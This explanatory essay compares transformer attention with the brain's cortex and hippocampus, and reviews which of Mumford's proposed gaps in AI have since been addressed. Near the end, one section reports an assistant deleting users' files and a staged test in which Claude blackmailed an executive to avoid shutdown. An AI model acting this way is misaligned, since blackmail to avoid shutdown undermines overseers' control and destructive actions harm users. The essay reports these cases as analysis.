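In 2020 Mumford thought layers 2/3A and 6 were the most likely places for a transformer-like step. The anatomical diagram he relied on shows feedback pathways in layers 1, 2, 3A and 6. Many cells in the middle layers connect to layer 1 through a long apical dendrite, but he doubted that the sparse signals along it could combine much information. Layer 2 pyramidal cells and some layer 6 neurons have compact dendrites, where signals from above and below could meet more easily. He preferred layer 6 because feedback there is more diffuse. Bursts in layer 5 show that apical input can have a large effect, but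 an all-or-nothing burst may still be too crude to compare dozens of features.

### Spikes and clocks

Mumford thinks one difference between the brain and a transformer will never disappear. Neurons send each other identical spikes with no central clock, whereas a transformer passes real numbers from layer to layer in a fixed order.

The importance of this depends on how spikes carry information. Most modellers assume that only the firing rate matters, because experimenters can't get a neuron to produce the same train of spikes twice. But measuring one neuron's rate may take 100 milliseconds, which is too slow for complicated calculations. In his 1997 paper, Mumford gives the usual answer that about 100 neurons send the same message, so their average is available in about 10 milliseconds.

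If each of those neurons fires randomly at 50 spikes per second, the group produces about 50 spikes in that time, give or take 7, so the message has an error of about 14%. People respond to complex cues in 200 to 600 milliseconds, which is only enough time for 20 to 60 such messages in a row. Antikythera's *Ourselves* lists a related objection to comparing networks with brains, which is that artificial networks often have dozens or even hundreds of layers, but a sensory signal often has time to cross only a few synapses before an animal must act.

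Other researchers think that the precise timing of spikes carries information. Moshe Abeles proposed that groups of about 100 neurons fire together within roughly a millisecond, each group setting off the next in what he called a synfire chain. In recordings from monkeys, he found patterns of spikes that recurred more often than expected by chance, especially when the animal chose or did something significant. Mumford wrote that if the brain works with synfire chains, models of it would have to be "totally different" from those based on firing rates.

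If neurons encode information in their firing rates, spikes are just a noisy way to send a real number, and attention might tolerate the noise. If they encode it in the timing of spikes, the cortex and the transformer have less in common than Mumford hopes. His "never" is too strong for machines, because engineers have built networks that use spikes, even if the leading AI systems don't.

### Learning without back propagation

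A transformer learns its queries and keys by back propagation. Mumford describes this training but doesn't propose a counterpart in the cortex. Spikes are also said to back propagate when they travel back into a neuron's dendrites, but that is a different process. In a transformer, back propagation sends errors down through the same weights that carried signals up. Axons carry signals in one direction, so the brain would need separate feedback connections, and it isn't clear how their strengths could match those of the forward ones.

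König and Negrello say that the brain has no global back propagation. They propose local learning rules that use only information available at the neuron. The synapses that carry values would strengthen or weaken according to the timing of spikes on either side. Queries and keys would come to match through bursts in layer 5. When a burst signals a match, the cell would adjust its basal synapses to better predict the activity of its apical dendrites.

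Other researchers think the brain could approximate back propagation. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues argued in 2020 that feedback changes the activity of lower neurons, and that synapses could use the size of that change in place of an explicit error signal.

The cortex could also perform attention with weights it learned in a completely different way, so Mumford's proposal could be right even if the cortex does not use back propagation. The two systems would then resemble each other only in how they work after learning.

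### Columns, memories and waves

König and Negrello give the most detailed comparison with cortical anatomy. They match each word with a cortical column, a narrow block of tissue that runs through all six layers. Input from the thalamus reaches layer 4 and provides the values. Feedback arriving in layer 1 provides the queries, and sideways connections between columns provide the keys. Groups of neurons within a column act as the heads. They think the brain may use fixed connections in early sensory areas instead of the flexible comparison, linking features that usually go together, such as two pieces of the same contour.

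They call this a hypothesis and don't claim that the cortex carries out the transformer's equations. They also describe the keys in two ways, as coming through sideways connections in one place and as the sensory input to the basal dendrites in another. This makes the scheme harder to refute, but it still predicts that neurons in one column should respond alike to simple stimuli and differently to rich scenes, and that context should affect layers 2/3 and 5 more than layer 4.

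James Whittington and Tim Behrens compare transformers with the hippocampus instead of the cortex. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Transformers Seem to Mimic Parts of the Brain*, their work builds on a model of memory that John Hopfield introduced in 1982. In 2020 Sepp Hochreiter's group noticed that newer versions of this model retrieve memories much as attention does. The present cue acts as the query, and stored memories take the place of the other words. Whittington and Behrens then changed how the transformer represents position, replacing places in a sentence with coordinates in a space. They showed that the result was mathematically equivalent to existing models of grid cells, neurons that help an animal keep track of its location.

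The proof relates two models, and the older one could be wrong about the brain, so the proof does not establish the magazine's claim that the hippocampus is "basically" a transformer in disguise. Behrens doubts that transformers will explain how the brain handles language.

Sejnowski focuses more on how the brain keeps context available. A transformer lays a sequence out in space, so it can access all the earlier words at once. He suggests that waves of activity travelling across the cortex do something similar, with only a few percent of neurons firing as each wave passes. In recurrent networks, such waves can extend working memory to about a minute.

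For longer periods, Sejnowski points to synapses whose strength changes when the neurons on either side fire within 10 milliseconds of each other. In slices of cortex, 50 or more pairings produce a lasting change, while the effect of fewer pairings fades over minutes or hours. He thinks these fading changes let us keep track of a lecture or an article. His proposal could explain how the brain holds information beyond the 100 milliseconds that a plateau lasts, but it doesn't explain how the brain matches a query to the right key.

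The Transmitter, the magazine that published Sejnowski's essay, has also published an article comparing language models and the brain at a larger scale. A language model feeds each word it produces back in as input, and the article compares this to the loop between the cortex and the basal ganglia, which helps animals learn sequences of actions.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

An experiment would first have to show that the cortex uses attention. Even a simple unit with a threshold can respond more strongly to two signals together, so finding that response in the cortex wouldn't be enough. Competition between matching items would be better evidence.

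In the example with "it", the weight on "cat" was 0.88. Adding another word with the same key as "cat" lowers that weight to 0.47, although nothing about "cat" has changed. Adding a word with the same key as "mat" instead lowers it only to 0.79. Experimenters could train an animal to interpret a picture using one of several earlier pictures, then add another picture that either matches the current one or doesn't. If the brain uses something like attention, adding a matching picture should reduce the influence of the earlier picture the animal was using much more than adding an equally vivid one that doesn't match.

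Experimenters could then disrupt one mechanism at a time. If silencing feedback to layer 1 abolishes the effect, that favours König and Negrello's proposal, whereas an effect that depends on layer 6 favours Mumford's. If the effect survives in the cortex without the hippocampus, Whittington and Behrens's model can't be the whole explanation. Longer delays between the pictures would test Sejnowski's idea, especially if experimenters could disturb the timing of the waves without changing the number of spikes. Mumford's dendritic multiplication would be the hardest to isolate, because drugs that block NMDA receptors do so throughout the cell, not only where x and y are supposed to meet.

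## What did Mumford think was missing, and has it been built since?

Mumford thought AI had adopted some of the brain's methods but still lacked much that brains have. He named most of the gaps in his 2020 essay and others in a 2019 post, his Beijing lecture and a May 2026 essay. Engineers have since built something to address each gap, though often not in the way he expected.

| What he asked for | What exists in late 2026 | Main difference from the brain |
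|---|---|---|
| Networks that produce new examples and find patterns (2019) | Image generators and language models | Prediction errors change the weights in training but don't correct perception |
| Transformers that can see (2020) | Transformers are standard in computer vision | They process a whole picture at once, on a fixed grid |
| Feedback to lower layers (2020) | Experimental designs, and models that reread their own output | An ordinary transformer has no feedback within one pass |
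| A way to join trained networks (2020) | New attention layers between existing networks | Signals may pass in only one direction |
| Memory like the hippocampus (2020) | Long contexts, retrieval and stored notes | Notes don't turn into changed weights |
| Senses and a body (2023) | Models that take in images, and robots built on them | Many models still learn mostly from recorded data |
| Agency (2026) | Agents that complete some paid work | The same network reads and plans |

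### Producing as well as labelling

Mumford (2019), in *Can an artificial intelligence machine be conscious?*, complained that a neural network only labels its input. Its output can indicate that a picture contains a face, but not that the network found the eyes first and used them to find the rest. He wanted an algorithm that could detect a new pattern in its data, name it, and then break new examples into named parts. He also wanted machines to picture things, as people do when they close their eyes and imagine a car with its wheels, doors and hood. Without this, he thought, AI couldn't come close to human intelligence, and the existing attempts were "not yet ready for prime time".

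He was slightly out of date, because Nvidia's StyleGAN was already producing convincing photographs of people who don't exist, and OpenAI had just announced GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs. Producing new examples is now routine. Many image generators learn by predicting the random noise that a program has added to pictures. To make a new picture, they start from pure noise and remove a little at a time, guided by a written description.

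It is less clear whether his other request, for networks that find patterns, has been met. BERT's vectors contained something close to parse trees, although nobody had labelled any. In *AIs and Humans with Agency*, Mumford (2026) gives another example, the autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the input from them. When it is trained on faces, the numbers represent things like age, gender and skin colour, but a person has to inspect them to find this out. Today's language models can name the parts of a car in a photograph, which is the parse Mumford wanted, but the list needn't reflect how the model recognised the car.

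Producing and perceiving are also less closely connected in these systems than in analysis by synthesis, where you recognise something by generating it. Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, note that imagining something activates the same brain areas as seeing it, and they describe next-word prediction as a form of predictive coding. But in predictive coding, an error quickly corrects the brain's current estimate of what is out there and also slowly changes the synapses. A language model's prediction errors only change its weights, the equivalent of synapses, and only during training. When someone uses the model, it processes an unexpected word in the same way as an expected one.

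### Transformers that can see

In October 2020 Mumford saw no "impressive headway" by transformers in computer vision. He blamed the size of images. Google's researchers had tried treating pixels as words, so attention might have to link any pixel to any other. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels and about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels.

Later that month, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which treats squares of 16 by 16 pixels as words. This divides the same picture into 196 squares, which form only 38,416 pairs. After pretraining on a large collection of images, the Vision Transformer was competitive with the best convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture, and it took substantially less computing to train.

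Mumford expected transformers to do better at vision if they learned from films or from robots with cameras. When an animal moves, near objects shift more than distant ones, which separates a figure from its background. He pointed out that dogs rarely recognise their owners in a photo but can run through dense woods at top speed. He was right that more data would help, but the Vision Transformer learned to classify objects from still pictures, so movement wasn't necessary for that task.

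In *Consciousness, Robots, and DNA*, Mumford wrongly credited the Vision Transformer with "a version of saccades", the jumps that eyes make. Eyes see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, so they jump to wherever the viewer needs detail. The Vision Transformer lays the same grid over every picture and processes all the squares together.

The basic Vision Transformer also avoids a constraint that Mumford thought shaped the whole visual system. He argued that the brain can support only one area with full resolution, the primary visual cortex, so higher areas would have to send signals back down to it to compare the proportions of a face with those of a remembered one. The Vision Transformer keeps a vector for every square of the image from its first layer to its last, so it has much less need to return to earlier layers.

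### Feedback from higher layers

Mumford proposed adding feedback to a network that has already learned to answer simple questions about its input. Programmers would add layers on top and train them on harder questions. The higher layers may then produce a result that should change the activity in the lower ones, just as realising that a blurry photo shows a cat lets you see its ear. For this, Mumford wanted "a new kind of transformer", with queries and values in the original network and keys in the higher layers.

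That arrangement is odd, because a key and its value normally come from the same item. Attention produces a weighted average of the values, so if the lower network supplies 4 and 8, the higher layers can move the result anywhere between them but can't make it 10. They could only select among signals the lower network already had, which is close to the view of feedback that Mumford had long argued against. To send down the detailed expectations he had in mind, the higher layers would have to supply the values as well as the keys.

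He also saw that feedback makes the calculation circular, since each level needs the other's result first. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020), which appeared eight months before his essay, describes a transformer that avoids this problem. It mixes the vectors from all its layers into one memory vector for each past word, and even the lowest layer can use that memory when the next word arrives. In an ordinary transformer, a layer can only use what lower layers made of the earlier words. Delaying the feedback by one word removes the circularity, but it prevents the model from processing all the words of a training text at the same time. The feedback also doesn't revise how the model processed the previous word.

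Later designs differ in where the feedback goes and what it carries. *TransformerFAM* (2024) connects middle layers, on the grounds that the top few are too specialised in producing output. It starts from the assumption that the brain handles feedback with the same attention mechanism as everything else, which is very close to Mumford's own view. *LSTMem* (2026) works through a text in blocks. After each block, it tests how well the higher layers can reconstruct what they stored, and uses their errors to correct the memories of lower layers. In Mumford's 1992 theory, by contrast, expectations go down and errors go up.

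A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times, feeding the output at the top back in at the bottom. According to *Looped World Models* (2026), Ouro, a family of looped language models from 2025, used its weights two to three times as efficiently as ordinary models. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) cites a finding that looped models reason about as well as ordinary transformers of the same computational depth but are much worse at memorising. That makes sense if storing facts takes up weights, because a looped model has fewer weights for the same amount of computation.

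Even without such designs, a language model has a loop, because each word it produces becomes part of its input. In *Are brains and AI converging?*, Sejnowski compares this with the loop between the cortex and the basal ganglia. The basal ganglia learn the value of each possible next action and take over sequences that an animal has practised often. He thinks the same brain loops came to produce sequences of words and thoughts.

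The comparison works better for producing sequences than for Mumford's kind of feedback, because the model sends very little information back to its bottom layer. If the vocabulary has 100,000 words and word pieces, each choice carries back at most about 17 bits, whereas a vector has thousands of numbers. In the usual design, the model also never revises the vectors of earlier words. If the end of a sentence changes the meaning of its beginning, only the later vectors can reflect the change.

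Models get around the narrow loop by writing out their reasoning and reading it again. In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) replaced the written steps with several passes through a looped transformer. With 3 billion weights, the looped model matched the model that wrote out its steps, and its reasoning phase was 2.5 to 6.9 times faster. The correct intermediate steps could still be recovered from its vectors.

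None of this settles whether machines need a loop like the brain's. In one theory of consciousness, the brain broadcasts selected information to many areas by circulating it between them. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes how Gurnee and colleagues found something comparable in an ordinary transformer, which passes information through its layers only once. They found a set of middle-layer representations that the model can put into words and needs for flexible tasks. They don't know whether a stack of layers can replace a loop, but their result makes feedback look less essential than Mumford thought.

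### Joining two trained networks

Mumford's example of merging is a robot with one network for vision and another for movement. It has to learn which muscle commands lead to which changes in what it sees. He thought engineers could avoid retraining everything by adding new attention layers on top, with queries in one network and keys in the other. They would train these layers on tasks that need both networks. The new layers would find ideas that the two networks had learned separately, such as their representations of space. He didn't say which network should supply the values.

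Flamingo, which Jean-Baptiste Alayrac and colleagues at DeepMind built in 2022, comes close. They took a trained vision network and a trained language model, froze the weights of both, and inserted new attention layers into the language model. The text supplies the queries, and the image supplies the keys and values. Each new layer also has a gate that starts at zero, so the language model at first works exactly as before and gradually learns how much to use the image.

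This confirms that Mumford's plan was practical. But Flamingo passes information only from vision to language, while connections between cortical areas generally run both ways. If you ask Flamingo about the dog's collar, the question affects what the language model takes from the image, but the vision network doesn't process the collar again in more detail. Senses can also be combined without merging. Google trained its Gemini models on text, images and sound together from the start.

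### Memory

Mumford wanted AI to have something like memory in its higher levels. He described the hippocampus as the highest layer of the cortex and said it holds current memories for a while, eventually moves some into the appropriate cortical areas, and forgets many others. He asked whether AI should imitate this but didn't answer.

Language models started with a different solution, keeping the recent past in a context window. GPT-4 could take in 128,000 tokens, which Muller, Churchland and Sejnowski (2024), in *Transformers and Cortical Waves*, put at about 240 pages. The brain can't replay every word of a conversation. Rao and colleagues think it manages by storing selected episodes in the hippocampus and keeping only a running summary in the cortex. They criticise the context window as a flat buffer in which models tend to overlook information in the middle. Another solution is retrieval,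 in which a program searches a database and adds what it finds to the context. It often finds documents that are on topic but misleading.

Rao and colleagues want models to write memories as well as read them, and to choose what to keep by how surprising it was. Many of today's agents write notes and consult them days later, which roughly covers the hippocampus's short-term job. The transfer to the cortex is still missing. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus replays episodes, sometimes in new combinations, and the cortex gradually learns from them. An agent's notes usually leave its weights unchanged, so after a year in an office it may have many notes about its colleagues but the same habits as on its first day. Developers can train a later model on records of past use, but then people decide what it should remember.

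### Senses, bodies and made-up answers

In his Beijing lecture, Mumford compared GPT to a blind person who can't move, and noted that even Helen Keller had touch and working muscles. He argued that because GPT has no experience of the world outside its texts, it makes things up, and Santa Claus "might as well exist as not". He proposed giving it senses, a robot body, practice in virtual worlds and constant access to the internet. He was pleased to find that Google had already begun this work with PaLM-E and RT-2, which connect language models to cameras and robot arms.

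Rao and colleagues identify the same problem, using an avocado as an example. A language model can write that an avocado is soft, but it has never pressed one. People who have handled objects can reject an imagined event that breaks the laws of physics, and Rao and colleagues think models hallucinate partly because they can't make that check.

Models without bodies hallucinate at very different rates, which would be unlikely if the lack of a body were the main cause. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None of these models learned by living in a body, so the difference must come from something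 else, most likely how their developers trained them to handle uncertainty.

The test measures factual recall, and having a body wouldn't help anyone remember the date of a treaty. Mumford's argument is stronger for mistakes about physical things, such as GPT-3's answer that a foot has two eyes, which he quoted in 2020. But later models got better at avoiding such mistakes without having bodies.

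Mumford underestimated robots in one respect. In 2026 he wrote that no robot could fold sheets and clothes, and that "LLM-like computation" was a poor fit for such skills. But the company Physical Intelligence had shown a robot folding laundry in 2024, with a control system built on a model trained on images and text.

### A frontal lobe for language models

By May 2026 Mumford thought the biggest gap was agency, the power to act in the real world. The back of the human cortex processes the senses and keeps a model of the surroundings. The frontal lobe, about 35% of the cortex, controls the muscles and, at its very front, makes plans. He compares a language model to the back of the cortex and says the model has no frontal lobe.

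People take about 20 years to connect the two. Long axons need myelin, an insulating sheath, to work properly, and it grows fastest in the first five years and again in adolescence. At four or five, children begin to understand that other people have minds of their own, and they start to play cooperatively. Mumford thinks office work requires much the same skill. In 2019 he called modelling other people's knowledge and goals "do-able with contemporary code" and said the missing ingredient was emotion. In 2026 he was content for agents to have no emotions, but thought they needed to learn about their co-workers slowly, as apprentices.

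He calls his design Shesha, after the many-headed serpent of Hindu mythology:

```
environment 1 ── agent 1 ──┐
environment 2 ── agent 2 ──┼── one language model
environment 3 ── agent 3 ──┘
```

In Mumford's proposal, the language model is the body and each agent is a head, with its own job, colleagues and sense of its role. Each head does the planning that a frontal lobe would do. Links similar to attention join the heads to the body. He models them on the default mode network, a set of brain areas, including the hippocampus and part of the prefrontal cortex, that become active together when people think to themselves about the past, the future or other people. He says the network's connections "feel a great deal like transformers", and suggests that long nerve tracts carry little information, much as an attention head reduces a word to 64 numbers. But many kinds of connection have limited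 capacity, so this similarity doesn't show that the tracts work like attention. Brain scans can show that these areas are active together, but not that they match queries to keys as attention does.

The cortex also doesn't divide so neatly into a back that senses and a front that acts. Rao and colleagues describe recordings from mice in which an upcoming movement affected almost the whole cortex, including the sensory areas. They too want separate networks for choosing actions, but would put one at every level of the hierarchy.

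Today's agents resemble Shesha from the outside, since a company can run many copies of one model, each with its own instructions, tools and notes. Within each agent, a single transformer both reads the situation and chooses the next step, without a separate module acting as a frontal lobe. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* gives a reason to doubt that adding such a module would be enough. For decades, computer vision researchers built separate modules for edges, shading and motion, but the combination never worked well, and joining modules for perception, planning and action may fail in the same way.

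### Planning with JEPA

Mumford doubts that deep learning is suited to planning and hopes that JEPA, a design by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, might be. He discusses a version from Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*. An encoder turns each video frame oₜ into a short vector zₜ, and a predictor estimates the next vector from the present one and an action aₜ:

zₜ = enc(oₜ),  ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ)

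Training reduces the squared distance between the predicted vector and the actual one. An encoder could make this distance zero by giving every frame the same vector, but the vectors would then carry no information about the frames. Another training term prevents this by forcing the vectors to spread out like a bell curve in every direction.

To plan, the program encodes a picture of the goal. Then it tries many random sequences of actions in the model, keeps those that end nearest the goal, tries variations on them, and repeats. After carrying out the first few actions, it looks again and makes a new plan. This is a search, and the weights stay fixed, though Mumford describes it as training the actions.

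JEPA also relies on deep learning. In LeWorldModel, both the encoder and the predictor are transformers, with 15 million weights in total. In simulation, the model learned to push a block into position and move a cube with a robot arm, making each plan in under a second. Its prediction error rose when an object jumped to a new place, but not reliably when one changed colour. Maes and colleagues say it can plan only a short way ahead and needs a hierarchy for longer tasks. Mumford says children take until adolescence to master plans made of smaller plans, so JEPA doesn't yet supply the equivalent of a frontal lobe that he thought was missing.

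### Have language models acted in the real world?

Mumford begins the 2026 essay by saying that language models have not made "decisions affecting the real world", but two of his own examples involve poor decisions that had real effects. OpenClaw, a personal assistant with access to its users' devices, deleted important files and answered emails in the wrong tone. Anthropic put Claude in charge of an office vending machine, and after an employee asked for a cube of tungsten as a joke, it ordered a supply that nobody wanted. His third example, in which Claude blackmailed an executive to avoid being switched off, came from a staged test with planted emails.

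The Remote Labor Index measures competence better than anecdotes do. It gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

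Agents therefore do work that people would pay for, although even the best one falls short on most projects. The index is a weaker test of the skill Mumford cares about most, because a freelance project comes with a brief and doesn't require the worker to get along with the same colleagues for years. He isn't sure where the training data for that skill would come from. He suggests novels, which he calls random samples from an author's beliefs about what can happen in society, but he doesn't know whether language models could learn from them. Language models have been trained on novels for years. BERT's training texts, for example, included thousands of self-published books, many of them fiction.
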